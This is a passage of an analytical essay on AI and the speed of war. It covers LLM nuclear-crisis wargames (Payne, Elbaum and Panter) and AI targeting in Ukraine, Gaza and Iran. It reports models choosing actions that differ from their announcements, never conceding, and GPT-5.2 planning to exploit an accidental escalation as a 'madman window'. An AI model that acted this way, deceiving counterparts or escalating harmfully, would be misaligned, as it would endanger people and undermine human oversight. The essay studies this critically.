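In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

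In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden value, such as 80 for a major conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

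Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). He counted any game in which a side chose an option worth at least 450. Two of the higher options, worth 850 and 950, are threats against cities and preparations to carry them out. A side could choose them before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. Payne says this happened three times, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

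The rules encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would be disastrous. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne wonders whether training teaches models to escalate but not to give in, or whether they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring rules, a model that conceded would usually lose territory.

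Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes warnings as well as strikes. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a response ratio, and it suggests that an exchange between such models would not reliably die out. But it doesn't show that the ratio is above 1, because the other 75 per cent includes cases in which the opponent stayed at the same level.

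The ratio probably also depends on which models face each other. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. The two games used different scenarios, so the models may not explain all of the difference.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one one to three steps higher. Only the model that had made the move knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, though the actions it had chosen, worth 725 and 950, were already extreme.

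A model could use its public statements to explain that it had escalated by accident, but in several passages that Payne quotes, models planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 described one of its own accidents as a "'madman' window" because the opponent might now think it unpredictable. A government that received a message through the US-China incident channel would likewise have to consider that its rival might be exploiting a real accident or inventing one.

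### What a deadline changes

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, but half of these games ended well before it because one side had gained a decisive lead. The table compares how the models behaved. The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline |
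| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Adding a deadline changed only GPT-5.2's behaviour much. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude and Gemini were about equally aggressive in both.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear attack. An army could misjudge an enemy's software in the same way, even after long observation, if the software had never been under that kind of pressure.

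If the games had differed only in their deadlines, chance would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2's only about 3 times in 1,000. The scenarios also differed, however, and Payne admits that he can't fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that their government faced violent overthrow and that "all options must be considered". The same scenarios without deadlines might have produced the same attacks.

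The contest over mineral deposits is a better test because nobody's survival was at stake. The side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 used or threatened to use nuclear weapons in both of its games in this scenario, and won both. In one, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike. Its stated reason was that there was "no future turn to recover".

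The opponent also had no later turn in which to retaliate. A model that strikes on the last turn of a game escapes most of the consequences, whereas a government that fires a nuclear weapon at a real deadline, such as the expiry of a mining permit, still has to face them afterwards. Part of the deadline effect may therefore be sensible play in a game with a known end.

Payne's deadlines also differ from the time pressure in a flash war. They limit how many turns a model has left, but it can reason as long as before within each turn. By contrast, the crew of an Aegis ship facing a missile has almost no time to think, even if the war goes on for months. The results support a worry about leaders who believe they are running out of chances, as a government might if it expected a rapid conventional defeat. To test the effect of having less time to think, researchers could limit how much a model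 may reason before it acts, while keeping the scenario and the number of turns constant.

### Making models more cautious

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because simple changes reduce escalation. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and varied its instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

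| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
| --- | --- |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8 per cent |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 28 per cent |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38 per cent |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48 per cent |
| Ask for thoughts on how to de-escalate | 57 per cent |

The last change also eliminated nuclear strikes, which had occurred about six times in ten games. This is encouraging, but ten games are too few to rule out a rare disaster. Even with no strikes in ten games, the chance of one in the next game could be as high as about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

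Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and all eight ran on the same cautious model, so their results do not show how an army would fare if only its own software were cautious. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four that it played against other models. Those losses partly reflect a scoring system that favoured the more aggressive side, but real opponents may take advantage of restraint too. A very low temperature also makes a model's decisions easier for an enemy to predict.

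Small changes can also unintentionally affect a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis, or running it again, led models to make different choices. It also cites Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English. His rates of nuclear use therefore describe particular models under particular instructions, and could be quite different in another language.

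### Readiness to escalate is not speed

In the earlier worked example, the growth of an exchange depended on the response ratio, the length of each cycle and the time people need to step in. Simulations with language models provide some evidence about the ratio but none about the other two, because both sides always move at the same time and no person tries to stop them. A turn in Rivera and colleagues' game stands for a day, but the results would be the same if it stood for a second or a year.

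Language models are also slow compared with weapons. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words in 329 turns, or about 1,200 words for each decision by each side. At a hypothetical 100 words a second, a model would need 12 seconds per decision. Two such models could exchange ten replies in two minutes. With a response ratio of 1.1, the last reply would be about 2.6 times as strong as the first act. By contrast, the explosive growth in the worked example required replies every second.

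The software that controls a weapon has a much narrower job than a language model playing a head of state. Aegis compares radar tracks with rules that officers wrote beforehand. It doesn't consider its reputation or guess what a foreign president believes. If it fires at the wrong aircraft, the likely causes are a bad track or a badly written rule, and the simulations provide no evidence about either.

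In response to this objection, Payne concedes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. But he says that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and he expects it to take on target selection and judgments about escalation. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who enters data on Russian troop movements into a model and asks it how to deter an attack.

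Rivera and colleagues think that keeping a person in charge of the decision is safer but still risky, because automation bias could leave the model deciding in practice. This is the danger in Price and colleagues' fictional war, where leaders approved each step that EARS and AMAS recommended. If real AI advisers resembled Payne's models, they might often advise leaders to escalate and very rarely advise them to concede.

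A model could also contribute to a true flash war without taking part in the exchange of fire, by advising a commander to switch ships to automatic fire or by helping to write the rules the weapons follow. The weapons would then react at their own speed, under rules a model had recommended days earlier. Lamparth and colleagues' players made a choice of this kind, and two of the three models gave the weapon a larger role than the experts did.

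The simulations therefore support one step in Scharre's argument that had rested on a comparison with markets. They show that automated decision-makers can answer escalation with more escalation even when nothing has malfunctioned, and that their developers may not know in advance when this will happen. The evidence is strongest for software that advises leaders and weak for software that fires weapons. Whether human supervisors could keep up with such an exchange remains untested.

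Researchers could test that step by letting each side reply as soon as it was ready and allowing a person to intervene only after a fixed delay. They would have to replace the chat models with the kind of software that weapons use. Armies keep that software secret, so outsiders would probably have to build their own version, and the result would depend on how closely it matched the original.

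## Evidence from recent wars fought with AI

Russia's war against Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza and the US-Israeli war on Iran have all involved AI. They offer a test of Allen and Husain's forecast that machines will run almost the whole decision cycle and that the slower side will lose. Armies use their real software in war, but they publish little about what it does.

In recent wars, AI has mainly sped up parts of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes how armies were working on this long before they had AI. In the Second World War, turning aerial photographs into a target file could take weeks or months. In 1991, Iraqi crews could fire a Scud missile and drive miles away before the Americans located the launcher. By 2002,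 the CIA could follow a man in Yemen with a Predator drone and kill him with a missile from the same aircraft.

Speeding up one step of an attack leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose analysts need ten hours to find a target, a commander needs one hour to approve it, and an aircraft needs two hours to reach it. If software cuts the analysis to seconds, the attack still takes about three hours, down from thirteen. To get close to Allen and Husain's instant cycle, an army would also have to automate the approval and keep its weapons near their targets.

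### Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have automated the final approach of an attack more than the decision to make it. With terminal guidance, a pilot selects a vehicle on screen and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the vehicle. Some interceptor drones use similar software to close in on attack drones that are hard to hit with manual steering. Target-recognition software marks vehicles and soldiers in drone video that would otherwise take many people to watch. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) says both armies are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI.

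People still decide where to attack and what to prioritize, and they usually choose the individual targets too. The software can follow a truck, but it doesn't assess whether destroying it is worth using a drone.

Faster attacks have not made the war in Ukraine short. Both armies watch the front so closely with drones that either risks heavy losses if it gathers vehicles for a breakthrough, so soldiers move in small groups and gain little ground. Each side soon copies or counters the other's new equipment. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025), Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, add that Russia relies heavily on large numbers of troops and weapons, which precise strikes alone are unlikely to defeat. They say both sides still seem to measure results in bodies and destroyed equipment.

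Husain and Allen expected fast machines to let an attacker concentrate forces at one point before the defender could react. In Ukraine, better sensors and quicker strikes seem to have helped the defender at least as much as the attacker. But officers still command both armies, so the war provides evidence about only the lower levels of hyperwar.

### Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used software at an earlier stage, to suggest targets. A system called Gospel recommends buildings, and another called Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The best-known evidence about human review comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target,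 and that the main check was whether the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Checking that each target was a man would not have caught civilian men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

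According to CNA, Israeli intelligence sources also said that the two systems allowed up to 100 civilian deaths, and occasionally more, in a strike on one suspected Hamas fighter. The officers who spoke to +972 linked civilian deaths on that scale to strikes on senior commanders. Either way, people must have chosen the limit, because a program cannot determine from data alone how many deaths are acceptable.

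Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that Israeli operators accepted the machine's recommendations "pretty uncritically". This is automation bias, but the reviews were short because the army wanted many targets, not because the enemy was fast. An officer reviewing a suspect who was at home could often have taken hours, whereas an Aegis crew has seconds because a missile is coming towards the ship. Hamas had nothing comparable to Israel's targeting systems, yet the war lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

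### Iran: what is known about the speed

American officers have been more open about the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't identify the tools. He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

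Cooper was describing how quickly the tools sift data. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI helped with the first screening of incoming data and left analysts free to verify it, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, reports that another general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. None of these statements means that a machine approved an attack in seconds.

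The number of targets is better documented, although every count comes from the US government.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 4 days | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 440 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 290 |

The first figure appears in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the second in *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), from Bulgaria's Banker, and the third in DefenseScoop's article. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the last figure, which comes from the White House. Cooper's testimony to the US Senate, *Statement for the Record* (2026), gave a slightly higher total of more than 13,500, but he was counting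 strikes, and a target may need more than one.

The pace of strikes was highest on the campaign's first day, for which planners had probably had weeks to prepare their lists, and then fell by more than half. If software had been setting the pace, it should have held steady or risen as new data came in. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that the American targeting software could process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before it included language models. If that is right, the software could list targets about 15 times as fast as American forces struck them. The supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets therefore probably limited the campaign more than the speed of analysis did.

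The pace doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. If 50 officers had divided the first day's 1,000 targets equally, each would have had 20 and could have spent 36 minutes on each one in a twelve-hour shift. The military hasn't said how many people did this work or how much of it they finished before the war.

Comparisons with earlier campaigns can also overstate the effect of AI. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University points out in Banker that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit about 2,000 targets, the number the United States hit in Iran in four days. That makes the Iran campaign about 45 times as fast. But Iran had bases, factories and air defences that planners could locate in advance, while many of Islamic State's fighters hid among civilians, so much of the difference would probably have existed without AI.

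### "The first AI war" and the school in Minab

GZERO Media calls the Iran war the first AI war, but it also quotes Bade as saying that most of the military's AI does mundane work such as moving supplies and predicting repairs. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that Iran is not the first war to involve AI, and Israel's earlier use of the AI systems Lavender and Gospel supports this.

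A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. The Americans reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude together with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, this was Claude's first use in major war operations. That would be a first for one kind of program, used to help people who still approved the strikes.

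It is less clear whether AI contributed to the worst known mistake of the war. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175, and most of the dead were children. In March, Chatham House found no confirmation that anyone had used AI to plan the strike. By November, media reports were blaming outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

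Old intelligence can mislead people just as easily. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He expects AI to speed up such errors if it simply copies what armies already do, and he thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

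### Two thousand people and twenty

It is false that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to reduce a team of 2,000 to 20, though the claim is widely repeated as proof of what AI can do. CNA attributes the claim to a Georgetown University investigation.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco found that the corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff.

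Probasco does not give the measurements behind the hundredfold reduction in staff she reports, and most of her evidence comes from interviews and from watching one exercise. The corps fired at practice targets, with no enemy hiding, using decoys or firing back. Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, so AI can't explain all of the reduction.

Army leaders also hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 did nothing else and divided the work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check every target. That is much closer to the reviews officers described in Gaza than to the popular picture of a commander thinking over a recommendation.

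### Who set the pace of escalation

Within a single attack, machines saved time. The larger steps of the Iran war, including the pauses, moved at the speed of governments.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran | Trump gives the order about ten hours before the US military announces the first strikes |
| 7 April | Trump announces a two-week ceasefire, later extended | Negotiations through Pakistan |
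| 17 June | The two countries sign a preliminary agreement | Two months of stalled talks |
| 25 to 27 June | Iran attacks two ships, the United States strikes Iran twice and Iran attacks Kuwait and Bahrain | The first American reply comes a day after the first attack |
| The following week | Both sides pull back and send delegations to Qatar | Leaders choose to pause |
| Early July | Iran attacks three more ships, and the United States strikes on two consecutive nights | Trump declares the ceasefire over |
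| Later in July | The United States hits bridges and power stations, and Iran hits a desalination plant in Kuwait | Both governments widen their targets over several days |

ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes the usual pattern before July. Iran hit commercial ships, the United States answered with limited strikes, and Iran then attacked American allies in the Gulf. The Associated Press article *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (2026), published by WTOP News, reports that Iran read the June agreement as letting it manage traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and treated an alternative route under American protection as a violation. The United States said the strait should be open to all. The two governments disagreed about who had broken the agreement first, so part of the escalation may have been inadvertent.

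The first attack, on 25 June, killed nobody and did no major damage, but the American reply hit missile, drone and radar sites. By 8 July, the United States was hitting 90 targets in one night. The response ratio was above 1, as a flash war requires, but each cycle lasted about a day, which gave leaders time to think. They stopped in late June but escalated in July, which shows that having people in charge of every step does not guarantee restraint.

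Software may still have affected these choices. A commander who can produce 90 targets within a day can offer the president an option that a slower staff could not, and leaders may be more willing to retaliate when a large reply is ready. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much this mattered. A former Mossad agent quoted by CNA claimed that "sixty seconds" were enough to carry out the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the American military build-up for the war had taken weeks.

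### The case against speed as a measure of success

In May, Cooper told the Senate that Iran could no longer project power across the region. In July, Iran was attacking ships and Gulf states again. By then Cooper was telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to officials cited by Axios, whose account O'Connor repeats. In November the war was still undecided. British maritime officials counted 17 attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz between 1 and 25 November, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a digest of press reports, and Trump said "we'll see what happens after January 1", according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

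The United States ran short of targets while Iran could still fight. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software was meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and it could not predict whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde made the general argument in June 2025, eight months before the war. They follow Martin van Creveld in separating efficiency, which means using less time and labour, from efficacy, which means achieving the aim of the war. An army can become more efficient and still fail to achieve that aim.

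They think armies confuse the two because they have borrowed their methods from business. Software turns the enemy into data that sensors can collect, such as vehicles, signals and movements. It records what the enemy does but not why he fights, which may determine when he stops. The US Army sent teams to study local society in Iraq and Afghanistan, then largely set their work aside as remote surveillance took over. The teams' findings did not fit a process built around targets.

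The habit of measuring success by targets struck also sustains itself. It gives more influence to the officers who run the targeting process, and people can blame a bad result on the process, so nobody has to answer for it. New tools produce more data, which require more tools. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde warn that an enemy represented in this way is "ever-present, thus never defeated", since the sensors will always find something else to hit.

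They support this with a long record of disappointments. During the Vietnam War, American computers processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, but the project was at best a mild success, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors. Precision weapons rose from 8 per cent of American munitions in the Gulf War of 1991 to 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003, yet precision strikes failed to kill the senior Iraqi leaders they targeted. Years of intensive targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

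The distinction between efficiency and efficacy is sound, and the Iran war fits it well, but a failure to win doesn't prove that fast targeting was useless. Judging that would require a comparison with the same war fought more slowly, which nobody can observe. Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent by 10 March, according to the Pentagon. Slower strikes on its launchers might have meant more missiles and more deaths. Bombing without a ground invasion had also often failed to bring down governments before AI existed, so the result is stronger evidence about air campaigns than about software.

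In the Lowy Institute's article, the researcher Ved Shinde applies the criticism to deterrence. He quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praising Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell", and replies that deterrence depends on people being able to see a conflict from the opponent's side and de-escalate. He borrows a thought experiment from Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 would have fired automatically at any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. As with the autonomy settings in RAND's wargame, the other side would have had to believe the threat, and a malfunction could have started the war the blockade was meant to prevent.

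Shinde's argument is about strategy, and he accepts speed at lower levels. He even says that Maven makes targeting decisions ten times as fast without any loss of judgment, a generous claim given how little anyone outside the military can check. The weak point in his argument is his faith in leaders, since those in Washington and Tehran had the ability he describes and still let the June agreement collapse.

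### Cheaper prediction and human judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that speed might make people more important. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, but a decision also needs data, judgment about what matters, and action. When predictions become easier to make, people use more of them and need more of whatever goes with them, much as cheaper cars increase the demand for roads. Good data and sound judgment should therefore become more valuable. In war both may be scarce, because the enemy hides and deceives and a government's aims are often unclear. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect long, confusing wars instead of quick robotic ones.

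When a program gives the probability *p* that a building is a military target, a commander must still judge whether *p* is high enough to strike. If a correct strike brings a gain *G* and a mistaken one causes a harm *H*, the commander should strike only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*). This threshold is 90 per cent for a commander who considers a mistake nine times as bad as a success is good, and 50 per cent for one who weighs them equally.

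Suppose the program has scored 1,000 buildings, spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. The cautious commander can expect about 10 mistakes from striking 200 of them, while the other can expect about 250 from striking them all. Both use the same software at the same speed, and its scores don't determine which commander is right.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) likewise argues that the technology doesn't lessen the need for human judgment. But an army may not provide the judgment it needs. If software produces ten times as many candidate targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which CNA quotes, accepts this kind of trade: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

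### Where there is no time for review

Supporters of automation can reply that human review is already impossible in some kinds of combat. Cooper reported that American and allied air defences intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles in 38 days. They came in salvos, so a crew might have had only seconds for each, even though the average was about one every seven minutes. A large drone swarm would pose the same problem, and a cyberattack can spread through a network before anyone reads the first alert.

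This is a strong reply for defence, but Goldfarb and Lindsay can accommodate it. They accept that machines can take over a decision when the data are good and people can state in advance what they want. Shooting down missiles often meets both conditions. People still exercise judgment, but earlier, when they write the rules and choose the settings. The Patriot accidents showed that those rules may not suit the situation in which the system is used.

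The reply is much weaker for the bombing of Iran, where the attacker chose when to begin and many targets were buildings, and weaker still for the Gaza lists. Armies that cite missile defence to justify quick reviews of planned strikes are using the need for speed in one task to excuse haste in another.

Swarms and cyber operations fall in between. Attack drones in Ukraine often arrive in large numbers, but they are a swarm only if they coordinate with each other. In a cyber attack, a defender may have to let software isolate a network immediately, but can usually leave any counterattack to people.

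### Two automated forces have yet to meet

None of these wars was fought between two forces with extensive autonomy. Hamas had nothing like Israel's systems. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, says nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield, though it thinks Russia may have helped Iran by passing on tactics developed in Ukraine. Allen and Husain can therefore argue that hyperwar has not been properly tested. But the United States and Israel had a large advantage in speed over Iran, and it did not bring the quick victory one would expect from Allen and Husain's theory.

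The war in Ukraine comes closest to a contest between machines, since interceptor drones chase attack drones and both may steer themselves. But interceptors, like ship defences, don't trigger a response from the other side's software, so these encounters are unlikely to escalate.

The absence of a flash war in these conflicts is also weak evidence because the governments had already gone to war. Flash war is most dangerous between forces that are not yet fighting, when a single shot can start a war. The ceasefire between April and July is more relevant, because American and Iranian forces were close together in the strait, but according to the public record, the two governments were responsible for the attacks that ended it.
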